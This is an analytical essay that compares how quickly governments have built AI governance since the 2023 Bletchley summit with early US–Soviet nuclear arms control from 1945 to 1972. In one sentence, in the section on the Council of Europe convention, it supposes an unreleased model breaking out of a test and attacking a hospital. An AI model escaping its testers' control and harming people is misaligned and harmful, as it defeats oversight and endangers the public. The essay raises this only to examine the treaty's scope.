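*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, states that the most capable general-purpose AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. It names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. It commits the signatories to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to developing policies at home, while recognising that national approaches may differ. The only deadline it sets is to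 meet again in 2024. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

China's signature was the summit's diplomatic achievement, but it covered only the general declaration. On the second day a smaller group discussed how governments and companies could test new models together. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, but not China, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul six months later, so the split between a broad group that agreed on general statements and a smaller one that cooperated on technical work goes back to the first summit.

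South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the statement, in which the other governments promised to work on thresholds for severe risks, the points at which a model's abilities would become too dangerous without further safeguards. They planned to have proposals ready before the next summit. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of Beijing, promised to publish their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This was the most specific promise from any of the four summits, but it was voluntary and came from companies rather than states.

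The Paris summit produced no government thresholds. The French hosts, with India as co-chair, had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and their statement focused mostly on making AI open, inclusive and sustainable. The United States and Britain declined to sign it for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security.

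Both governments signed in New Delhi a year later, as did China and, according to ThePrint (2026), Russia. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations on the day. Within a few days, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU, and Vikaspedia, an Indian public information portal, lists 91 countries and organisations. The totals probably differ because governments went on signing after the summit closed.

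The text signed in New Delhi was milder than the Bletchley text. The signatories agreed that secure and trustworthy AI matters for building trust and spreading AI's economic benefits, but they made no concrete commitments. In the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, they "take note" of a charter on wider access to AI, which they describe as "voluntary and non-binding". Companies in New Delhi made voluntary promises, mainly to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Unlike the companies in Seoul, they did not promise to hold back a dangerous model.

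*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) calls this a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. The shift was partly the hosts' choice. India was the first country of the global South to hold the summit, and a government whose citizens lack computing power, or tools in their own languages, has good reason to put access first. Fortune (2026) reports that many had hoped the summit would help middle powers prevent the gains from AI from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies, and that some of them left with mixed feelings.

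All four summits are at level two of the commitment scale, so by that measure nothing changed in 27 months. The promises became weaker after Seoul, while the number of signatories more than tripled. It is easier to get 88 signatures on a text with weak commitments, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of progress.

The summits are also getting further apart. The second came 202 days after the first, and the fifth is due 486 days after the fourth. Switzerland has scheduled it for 21 and 22 June 2027 in Geneva. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives its theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and says it will address the safe use of AI as well as its opportunities. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

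### A scientific report and a network of institutes

Two projects from the first summits have outlasted the original agenda. One is a report on the state of the science, which the British government commissioned at Bletchley and asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair. He published an interim version on 17 May 2024, 197 days after the summit. The first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Thirty countries, including China, nominated members of the first full report's advisory panel, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD.

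The report was the first multilateral arrangement on AI to reach level four, a mechanism in operation. It got there quickly partly because governments have little to do. They name an adviser, receive a summary of the evidence, and face no consequences if they ignore it.

The second project is a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The smaller Seoul group announced the plan in May 2024, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were nine countries and the EU, the same governments as in the Bletchley testing session but without Germany and Italy and with Kenya added. China was again not a member.

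The members still cooperate, but the network and two of its institutes have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. The Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The changes show how unwelcome the word "safety" had become in Washington, but they matter less than they may seem to, because testing a model for dangerous abilities is much the same job under any of these names.

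### What the United Nations has set up

The UN's work on AI began with unusual agreement. In March 2024 the General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI for development. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their own AI skills and infrastructure. The two countries backed each other's resolutions, and both were adopted without a vote.

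| Date | Step | Who took part | Commitment level | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | General Assembly resolution led by the US | All members, by consensus | 2 | – |
| 1 July 2024 | General Assembly resolution led by China | All members, by consensus | 2 | 102 |
| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | All members, without a vote | 3, mechanism agreed | 83 |
| 26 August 2025 | Assembly sets terms for a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue | All members, by consensus | 3 | 338 |
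| 12 February 2026 | Assembly appoints the Panel | 117 in favour, 2 against | 3 | 170 |
| July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, Geneva | Open to all members | 4, mechanism operating | About 145 |
| 23 September 2026 | Security Council briefing | 15 Council members | 1, meeting held | About 80 |

General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations, so the two texts of 2024 belong at level two. That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact as part of a wider pact on reforming the UN. In it they agreed to create an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on how to govern it, but left the details to later talks, which took 338 days. If an agreed mechanism counts from its announcement, as the US–China incident channel does, the UN reached level three with the compact, 733 days before Washington and Beijing did on their own.

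The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than for their governments and write an annual summary of the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers, with its second session due in New York in 2027. Neither body can set rules or inspect laboratories, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. The General Assembly limited both bodies to the non-military uses of AI, which made agreement easier but excluded the subjects that most resemble arms control.

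The early consensus did not last. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation called the Panel an overreach by the UN. The appointments passed easily because the Assembly decides such matters by majority and no state has a veto. A UN body can therefore start work over American objections, but it is much less clear that American companies or agencies would give it information they do not want to share.

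The Security Council is the one UN body whose decisions can legally bind every member state. It first met on AI in July 2023, before Bletchley. On 23 September 2026, two days before Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei briefed the council on the risks of advanced AI, according to the Associated Press. Briefings create no obligations, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto binding action.

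### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the only binding text in this record, is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The history of the Council of Europe's AI convention fits the phases that Bennett describes for arms control treaties, with years of preparation and then a shorter negotiation. According to the Council of Europe, one committee began examining in 2019 whether a treaty was feasible, and a second took over in 2022 to draft and negotiate it. The 46 member states wrote the text with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and several other non-members. China did not take part. The Council adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), during the busiest fortnight in the record.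 American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva three days earlier, Bengio's interim report happened to come out the same day, and the Seoul summit opened four days later.

| Date | Step | Commitment level | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Committee begins to study feasibility | 1 | – |
| 2022 | New committee begins drafting | 1 | About three years |
| 17 May 2024 | Council of Europe adopts the text | 2 | About two years |
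| 5 September 2024 | Convention opens for signature in Vilnius; ten signatories | 5, binding agreement, if counted from signature | 111 |
| 15 May 2026 | EU becomes the first to ratify | 5 | 617 |
| None by 4 December 2026 | Entry into force | – | Open interval of 820 since the convention opened for signature |

The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026, of which only the EU had ratified. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* reports that the EU ratified it at a meeting of Council of Europe ministers in Chișinău, Moldova.

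Under Article 30 of the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), five signatories must ratify the convention, including at least three of the Council's member states. It enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since that requirement was met. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, the earliest possible date would have been 1 February 2027, so the convention could not have been in force in early December 2026.

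Only 15 of the 21 signatories are member states, which also narrows the field of possible ratifiers. The EU counts as one of the five required ratifiers but not as a member state, and none of its 27 members has signed separately. The three necessary member states will have to come mainly from the 15 that have signed, which range from the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland to Andorra and San Marino.

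Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, offers two explanations for the delay. The first is routine, since ratification may require a parliamentary vote, legal checks and new domestic laws. The second is that entry into force would bring the Conference of the Parties into operation, where members would interpret the convention, follow how each of them applies it and gradually form shared expectations. A government that only signs gets credit for supporting the first AI treaty without having to do any of this. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis the article draws on, calls this "expressive hard law", a treaty that is binding in form but for now works mostly as a signal. Signing still obliges governments not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while they decide whether to ratify.

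The convention leaves out most of what the United States and China discuss with each other. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. The European Commission (2025) explains that the defence exclusion follows from the Council of Europe's statute, which keeps defence out of its work. The negotiators therefore could not have written an arms control treaty through the Council.

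The text also excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns this stage, when a company is training and testing a model it has not released. If such a model broke out of a test and attacked a hospital, it might well come under the exception and so be covered. There is no Conference of the Parties yet, so no agreed body can settle the question.

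The Council of Europe's AI convention covers private companies only loosely. Each party may either apply the convention's principles to them directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option, Ukraine chose the second, and the EU will rely on its existing AI Act. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had always wanted the treaty to cover private companies. When the draft appeared, Karine Caunes of CAIDP, a group that campaigns for AI policy based on human rights, said it did not fully cover the systems with the greatest impact, which companies run.

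China cannot currently join the Council of Europe's AI convention. Only the Council's members, the EU and the states that helped draft the convention may sign it. Other states can join only after it enters into force, and only if all the parties agree to invite them.

Despite these gaps, the convention can change how fast AI diplomacy appears to have moved. If a treaty counts from the day it opens for signature, governments produced a binding agreement on AI 308 days after Bletchley, which is very fast by the standards of arms control. If the convention doesn't count, governments had gone 1,128 days since Bletchley without a binding agreement as of 4 December 2026.

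Even if the convention counts, the figure of 308 days is misleading because the talks did not start at Bletchley. They took about five years from the feasibility study to signature, and a little over two from the start of drafting. It is better to record the convention as a binding agreement on human rights, with its own start date, than to use it as evidence of how long rival powers need to limit a dangerous technology. It does suggest that a new AI treaty of any kind takes years. In this case the partners were mostly friendly, and the terms left each of them a good deal of freedom.

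Some politicians want something closer to arms control. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that included a call for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, for technologies that affect global security. The resolution opened no negotiations, though The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that members wanted the EU to take a leading role.

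### Summits on military AI

Governments have dealt with military AI outside the Council of Europe and the new UN bodies, which do not cover it. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on the responsible use of AI by armed forces nine months before Bletchley.

| Date | Step | Who endorsed it | Commitment level | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2023 | First REAIM summit, The Hague | About 60 states, including the US and China | 2 | – |
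| 10 September 2024 | Second REAIM summit, Seoul | 61 states, including the US but not China | 2 | 572 |
| 5 February 2026 | Third REAIM summit, A Coruña, Spain | 35 of 85 states attending, without the US or China | 2 | 513 |
| 21 November 2026 | Review conference on conventional weapons, Geneva | Parties to the convention, by consensus | 2 | 289 |

The general AI summits gained signatories as their texts grew milder, whereas the REAIM summits on military AI lost major signatories as their texts became more demanding. In The Hague, delegates issued a short call for responsible use that committed governments to almost nothing. In Seoul, they endorsed a longer "blueprint for action" on human control and risk assessment, but China, which had endorsed the Hague call, did not sign on. In A Coruña, the United States also declined to endorse the summit's text.

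China refused the Seoul blueprint two months before it accepted the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Beijing had negotiated the Lima wording directly with the United States, the one country whose behaviour it was meant to match. The Seoul blueprint was a general text drafted largely by American allies, and it offered China much less in return.

### The autonomous weapons talks

Autonomous weapons, which campaigners call killer robots, select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI, and many military drones are not autonomous in this sense because a human operator still picks the target.

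Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties are considering whether to add one for autonomous weapons. They decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. A group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible text but did not decide whether it should be binding.

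The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for stronger laws of war, and he plainly wanted a treaty, but he follows the wording closely enough for a reader to judge it.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority of delegations then supported a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening the key words were all in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which few delegates seemed to understand. It became an ordinary "protocol", then an instrument with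 binding and non-binding provisions. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The final mandate gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the mandate a "significant achievement" and says the path to a binding instrument is still open (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. In Løvold's view, the process lets Russia or the United States stop any move towards binding rules.

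The Geneva outcome is a level-two step, agreed wording about further work. Nakamitsu is right that the mandate rules nothing out, and an agreed task with a deadline is some progress after a decade of discussion. But the parties will also take the next decision by consensus, and nothing agreed in Geneva makes Russia more likely to accept the word "negotiate" in 2028.

The US administration may be willing to endorse human involvement in military decisions as a principle but not to be bound by it. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on the Guardian, describes Russia as the main obstacle but adds that the United States did not support binding rules either. On 20 November, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing over the mandate, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in military decisions. These positions look inconsistent, but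 the administration could hold both if it accepts the principle without the obligation, and its record at the other forums fits that reading.

More than 100 states wanted a treaty, according to the same report, and in October a committee of the General Assembly had approved a resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 states supported. Supporters could move the talks out of the consensus forum. Campaigners against landmines did this in the 1990s, and sympathetic governments concluded a ban in 1997, about a year after Canada invited them to negotiate one. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way might come just as quickly, but those three countries would probably not join it either.

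## How long early nuclear arms control took, 1945 to 1972

Nuclear arms control also began at the United Nations, where American and Soviet diplomats started talks on controlling atomic energy within a year of Hiroshima. The UN commission hosting the talks gave up three years later. The United States and the Soviet Union did not reach a bilateral agreement on the danger of nuclear war until June 1963, and did not limit their own long-range missiles until May 1972. They reached other agreements between those dates, usually in clusters and sometimes after only a few weeks of formal talks.

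The table lists the main steps and failures in the same form as the AI record. It leaves out most of the meetings of the 1950s, when UN disarmament bodies talked for years without agreeing on a text.

| Date | Step | Who took part | Commitment level | Days since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 1945 | Declaration on international control of atomic energy | US, UK, Canada | 2, statement agreed | – |
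| 26 December 1945 | Agreement in Moscow to sponsor a UN commission | US, UK, Soviet Union | 3, mechanism agreed | 41 |
| 24 January 1946 | General Assembly creates the commission | UN members | 3 | 29 |
| 14 June 1946 | Commission opens; US presents the Baruch Plan | 12 members | 4, mechanism operating | 141 |
| 30 December 1946 | Commission approves the American principles | 10 in favour; Soviet Union and Poland abstain | No new level | 199 |
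| 29 July 1949 | Commission ends its discussions | 9 in favour, 2 against | Failure | 942 |
| 23 October 1956 | Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 81 states | 5, binding agreement | 2,643 |
| 21 August 1958 | Experts agree on how to detect nuclear tests | 4 Western and 4 Eastern states | 2 | 667 |
| 31 October 1958 | Test-ban talks open; testing stops within days | US, UK, Soviet Union | 1, meeting held | 71 |
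| 1 December 1959 | Antarctic Treaty | 12 states | 6, binding agreement with verification | 396 |
| 1 September 1961 | Soviet Union resumes testing | – | Failure | 640 |
| 20 June 1963 | Hotline memorandum | US, Soviet Union | 3 | 657 |
| 5 August 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | US, UK, Soviet Union | 5 | 46 |
| 30 August 1963 | Hotline starts working | US, Soviet Union | 4 | 25 |
| 17 October 1963 | UN resolution against nuclear weapons in space | UN members, unanimously | 2 | 48 |
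| 27 January 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | US, UK, Soviet Union and others | 5 | 1,198 |
| 1 July 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | US, UK, Soviet Union and 59 others | 6 | 521 |
| 30 September 1971 | Accident-measures agreement and hotline upgrade | US, Soviet Union | 3 | 1,186 |
| 25 May 1972 | Incidents at Sea agreement | US, Soviet Union | 3 | 238 |
| 26 May 1972 | SALT I agreements | US, Soviet Union | 6 | 1 |

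The agreements on crisis communication, accidents and conduct at sea legally bound the United States and the Soviet Union, but they are at level three because they did not limit either country's weapons.

### The commission that gave up in 1949

The first steps were quick. The United States, Britain and Canada, which had worked together on the bomb, issued a declaration on international control 101 days after Hiroshima. *Disarmament Negotiations*, a chronology that American officials compiled for President Dwight Eisenhower, records that the Soviet Union agreed to a UN commission 41 days later. The General Assembly then created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution, according to EBSCO.

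Bernard Baruch, President Harry Truman's appointed representative, presented the American plan when the commission opened on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, and no state could veto its decisions. The United States would give up its bombs once effective controls existed. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons before establishing controls, and destroying all stocks within three months of ratification. Moscow would keep its Security Council veto over any system of control. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US House of Representatives, finds that the two positions changed little in the negotiations that followed.

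It is hard to say when these talks failed. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the American principles by ten votes to none, which the New York Herald Tribune called "a historic agreement on major principles" in a report that appears in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Soviet Union had abstained and could block the plan in the Security Council, so the Department of Energy's *International Control* describes it as a dead letter by early 1947. The commission voted to adjourn indefinitely in May 1948. That November the General Assembly asked it to see whether more work was practicable, and on 29 July 1949 the commission answered that the differences were "irreconcilable at the Commission level", according to the United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949). Its permanent members went on consulting, and Wu dates the final suspension to November 1949.

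The talks therefore lasted 199 days, 703 days, 1,141 days or nearly three and a half years, depending on the end date. The table uses July 1949, when the commission voted that further discussion would serve no useful purpose. The Northern Advocate's *Atomic Commission Suspends Activities* (1949), a New Zealand newspaper report from the next day, also treated the vote as the end of the talks.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb a month later, on 29 August. Wu gives the date as 23 September, the day Truman announced the test. Using that date would shorten every lag measured from the Soviet test by 25 days.

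Moscow may never have wanted an agreement. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Joseph Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. If Gromyko was right, the three years measure only how long diplomats kept talking, not how long a deal would have taken. They still belong in a count that starts at Hiroshima, because an unwilling rival is one of the most common causes of delay, and leaving out every period of unwillingness would make almost any diplomacy look quick.

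The commission also shows a weakness in the commitment scale. It reached level four, a mechanism in operation, 312 days after Hiroshima, but it produced no control over any weapon or reactor. Level four requires only that an arrangement is operating, so a committee can meet it for years without producing results.

### An atomic agency and an empty continent

Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2016) records that 81 nations unanimously approved its statute on 23 October 1956, which was 1,050 days after the speech. The statute came into force on 29 July 1957, exactly eight years after the old commission's last resolutions. Goldschmidt (1977), in *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, counts more than ten years from the first proposals for control.

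The statute required far less of governments than the Baruch Plan would have. The agency would promote peaceful uses of atomic energy and inspect projects that it assisted or that states placed under its safeguards, while the nuclear powers kept their weapons. The table therefore puts the statute at level five, even though it gave the agency inspectors.

The Antarctic Treaty was the first to reach level six. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent, and its parties may send observers to inspect one another's stations. Moscow accepted much stronger inspection rights there than it would at home, but none of the twelve signatories had nuclear forces in Antarctica to inspect or give up.

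The Antarctic Treaty also took much longer to negotiate than its formal conference suggests. The conference in Washington lasted 47 days, from 15 October to 1 December 1959, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. But Eisenhower had invited the other governments on 3 May 1958, 577 days before the conference ended, and The Antarctic Sun, a newspaper for the American research stations in Antarctica, describes nearly 18 months of preliminary talks. Ratification by all the signatories then took until 23 June 1961.

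### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union first proposed a ban on nuclear tests in May 1955, as part of a general disarmament plan. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, like Fearon, describes the proposals of those years as mostly for show. More serious work began in Geneva in 1958, when scientists from East and West met from 1 July to 21 August to discuss how to detect secret tests (Scoville, *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*).

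The experts agreed that a network of 170 control posts could detect most tests, including 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, but left it unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide on inspections. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified documents to trace what followed. The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop American testing for a year if the other two nuclear powers did the same. All three held last-minute tests in September and October, opened negotiations on 31 October, and then stopped testing.

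The moratorium lasted 34 months. During it, the three governments did more than the 1963 treaty would require, because they also gave up underground tests. They had no joint text, however, so the episode counts only as the opening of talks on the commitment scale, and a record of signed documents alone would omit it. Without a text, the parties also had no legal obligation to keep their promise. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. Together they tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

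### What the two governments agreed about the hotline

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which an American and a Soviet negotiator signed in Geneva on 20 June, commits the two governments to set up a direct link "as soon as technically feasible", keep it running and deliver messages promptly to their leaders. The main text is only a few sentences long. An annex sets out the technical details, which make up most of the document.

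| Item | What the governments agreed |
|---|---|
| Terminals | One in each country, with telegraph-teleprinter equipment |
| Main circuit | A full-time telegraph line through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki |
| Second circuit | A full-time radio link through Tangier, for coordination between operators and as a backup |
| Languages | Washington writes in English, Moscow in Russian |
| Printing equipment | Each side gives the other four sets, with spare parts for a year, free of charge |
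| Encoding equipment | The United States supplies four sets for the Moscow terminal, and the Soviet Union pays for them |
| Keys to the code | Each side prepares the tapes that the other needs to decode its messages, and delivers them through the other's embassy in its own capital |
| Cost of the line | Moscow pays as far as Helsinki, Washington as far as London, and they split the stretch between |

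A third party could in principle cut the cable, so the annex required operators to be able to switch to the radio promptly. The two governments could also agree to add a second telegraph line.

The annex provided for written messages rather than a voice connection, which gave translators time and left less room for a leader to misspeak. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, not the White House. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone in the White House* describes how four American teletype machines went to the Kremlin, while machines made in East Germany reached the Pentagon through the Soviet embassy.

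The Americans sent the first message on 30 August. It was a test sentence about a quick brown fox that uses every letter of the alphabet, followed by the ten digits. According to EUCOM, the American military command in Europe, the message was meant to check every key on the machine. The hotline began operating 71 days after the agreement was signed.

The American and Soviet governments did not define the "emergency" the hot line was meant for. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a State Department narrative, quotes a December 1962 working paper in which the United States argued that listing in advance every situation in which the leaders might use the line was neither necessary nor desirable. They could leave the term undefined more easily than the governments now planning an AI incident channel, because only the two leaders would send messages and each could judge what was worth sending. During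 the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the Americans used the line to prevent a misunderstanding about their fleet's movements in the Mediterranean.

How long the hotline took to negotiate depends on where its history begins. The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and a 1958 conference on the subject achieved little. In April 1962 the United States suggested rapid communications between leaders as one item in a draft treaty on general disarmament. Moscow proposed something similar in July, but only as part of its own disarmament programme. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, the Americans offered the link as a separate measure. This was probably the decisive change, because the two sides could now set up a telegraph line without first agreeing on disarmament.

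The agreement came 190 days after that offer of 12 December 1962, 428 days after the American draft treaty, and about nine years after the Soviet proposals of 1954.

The quick installation was also not typical of later work on the hotline. On 30 September 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits, which did not start working until 1978. According to the U.S. Department of State, a working group of the SALT delegations had negotiated the agreement. The upgrade needed ground stations and two satellite systems, whereas in 1963 the engineers had leased existing telegraph lines and installed ordinary machines.

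### The test ban, from eighteen years to three weeks

The Limited Test Ban Treaty offers the widest choice of start dates. The table counts to its signature in Moscow on 5 August 1963.

| Start date | Lag in days | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing of Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 6,573 | 18.0 |
| First Soviet nuclear test, 29 August 1949 | 5,089 | 13.9 |
| American "Bravo" test, 28 February 1954 | 3,445 | 9.4 |
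| First Soviet proposal for a test ban, May 1955 | About 3,000 | 8.2 |
| Experts' conference opens, 1 July 1958 | 1,861 | 5.1 |
| Test-ban negotiations open, 31 October 1958 | 1,739 | 4.8 |
| President John F. Kennedy's speech at American University, 10 June 1963 | 56 | 0.2 |
| Moscow talks open, 15 July 1963 | 21 | 0.1 |

The longest lag is more than 300 times the shortest, but each is useful for a different question. Hiroshima is the right starting point for asking how long people lived with nuclear weapons before governments restricted their testing. The first Soviet test is the starting point for asking how long restrictions took once two rivals each had a programme to restrain. Fallout from the Bravo test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and made atmospheric testing a public grievance worldwide, so Bravo is the best starting point for timing the response to that danger. The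 JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* starts in 1955 and describes more than eight years of difficult negotiations, then says the delegations in Moscow finished in 12 days.

The experts' conference is probably the fairest starting point for the negotiation, because it was the first time the two sides worked together on the question that held up the treaty, and the talks continued from there with interruptions. The Moscow talks look fast only because most of the work was done before they began. The United States had already proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere, outer space and the seas in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected it until the late spring of 1963.

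Most of the delay came from the dispute over inspecting underground tests. Washington at one point wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and later asked for fewer than ten, while Moscow usually offered three and feared that inspectors would find out how weak it was. The limited treaty did not cover underground tests, so it did not require inspectors.

Chance also affected the timing. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had narrowed a broader agreement to two open questions, which Eisenhower and Khrushchev were to take up at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. If the leaders had signed in Paris, the agreement would have come less than two years after the experts' conference instead of five. They might well have failed anyway, since the number of inspections was one of the open questions. But if a single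 incident could more than double the wait, the time one treaty took is weak evidence of how long such treaties need.

The signature and ratification dates of the Limited Test Ban Treaty can be easy to confuse. A photograph in U.S. Mission Geneva's *Milestones in U.S.-Russian Arms Control* (2012) shows Kennedy signing the treaty in October 1963, but he was ratifying a text that his secretary of state had signed in August. The treaty came into force on 10 October, 66 days after signature.

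### Keeping weapons out of space and out of new hands

The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit and from the Moon. Its drafters clearly drew on the Antarctic Treaty, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1967). The department calls both "nonarmament" treaties because they kept weapons out of places that had none. It traces the effort behind the Outer Space Treaty to early 1957, when the United States proposed international verification of tests of space objects.

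In October 1963 the General Assembly unanimously asked states not to put weapons of mass destruction in space. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the United States supported this without verification provisions because it estimated that its own tracking systems could detect such launches. The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft treaty on 16 June 1966. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* says that negotiators agreed on a common text within six months, and the treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967.

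The Outer Space Treaty was signed 225 days after the two drafts, a little over three years after the UN resolution and about ten years after the first American proposal. It entered into force 256 days after signature.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took longer because it needed the agreement of far more governments. It requires states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* traces the idea to Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, who won General Assembly resolutions on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1959, 1960 and 1961. The United States put forward a draft treaty in August 1965. The official history of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) dates the breakthrough to between September 1966 and August 1967. The US Department of State's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation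 Treaty* confirms that the American and Soviet co-chairmen of the Geneva disarmament committee submitted a shared draft on 24 August 1967.

The shared draft ended most of the bargaining between Washington and Moscow, but the treaty did not open for signature until 1 July 1968, 312 days later. Much of that time was spent persuading other states. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, Australia's prime minister opposed giving up the nuclear option for as long as 25 years, the treaty's proposed term at the time. Fearon predicted this effect, in which governments bargain harder over a commitment that will last. The treaty came into force on 5 March 1970, 612 days after it opened for signature.

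The Non-Proliferation Treaty took almost nine years to negotiate counting from the first Irish resolution, 2.9 years from the American draft of 1965, and less than a year from the draft shared by the United States and the Soviet Union. The American draft is the most useful starting point because the Irish resolutions called for an agreement but gave governments no treaty text to negotiate.

### The agreements of 1971 and 1972

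President Lyndon Johnson proposed talks on missile defences to Moscow in January 1967. On the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, he announced that the two governments had agreed to discuss limiting strategic arms. Seven weeks later the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, and Washington postponed the talks. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969.

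The first agreements from the SALT talks covered nuclear accidents and improvements to the hotline, not the size of arsenals. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the delegations had set up a working group on each subject. The two governments signed both agreements on 30 September 1971, 682 days after the talks opened. In the accident-measures agreement, each side promised to improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons and to notify the other at once of an incident that could risk nuclear war. This agreement is the nearest Cold War counterpart to the AI incident channel, though it came eight years after the hotline that would carry its most urgent warnings.

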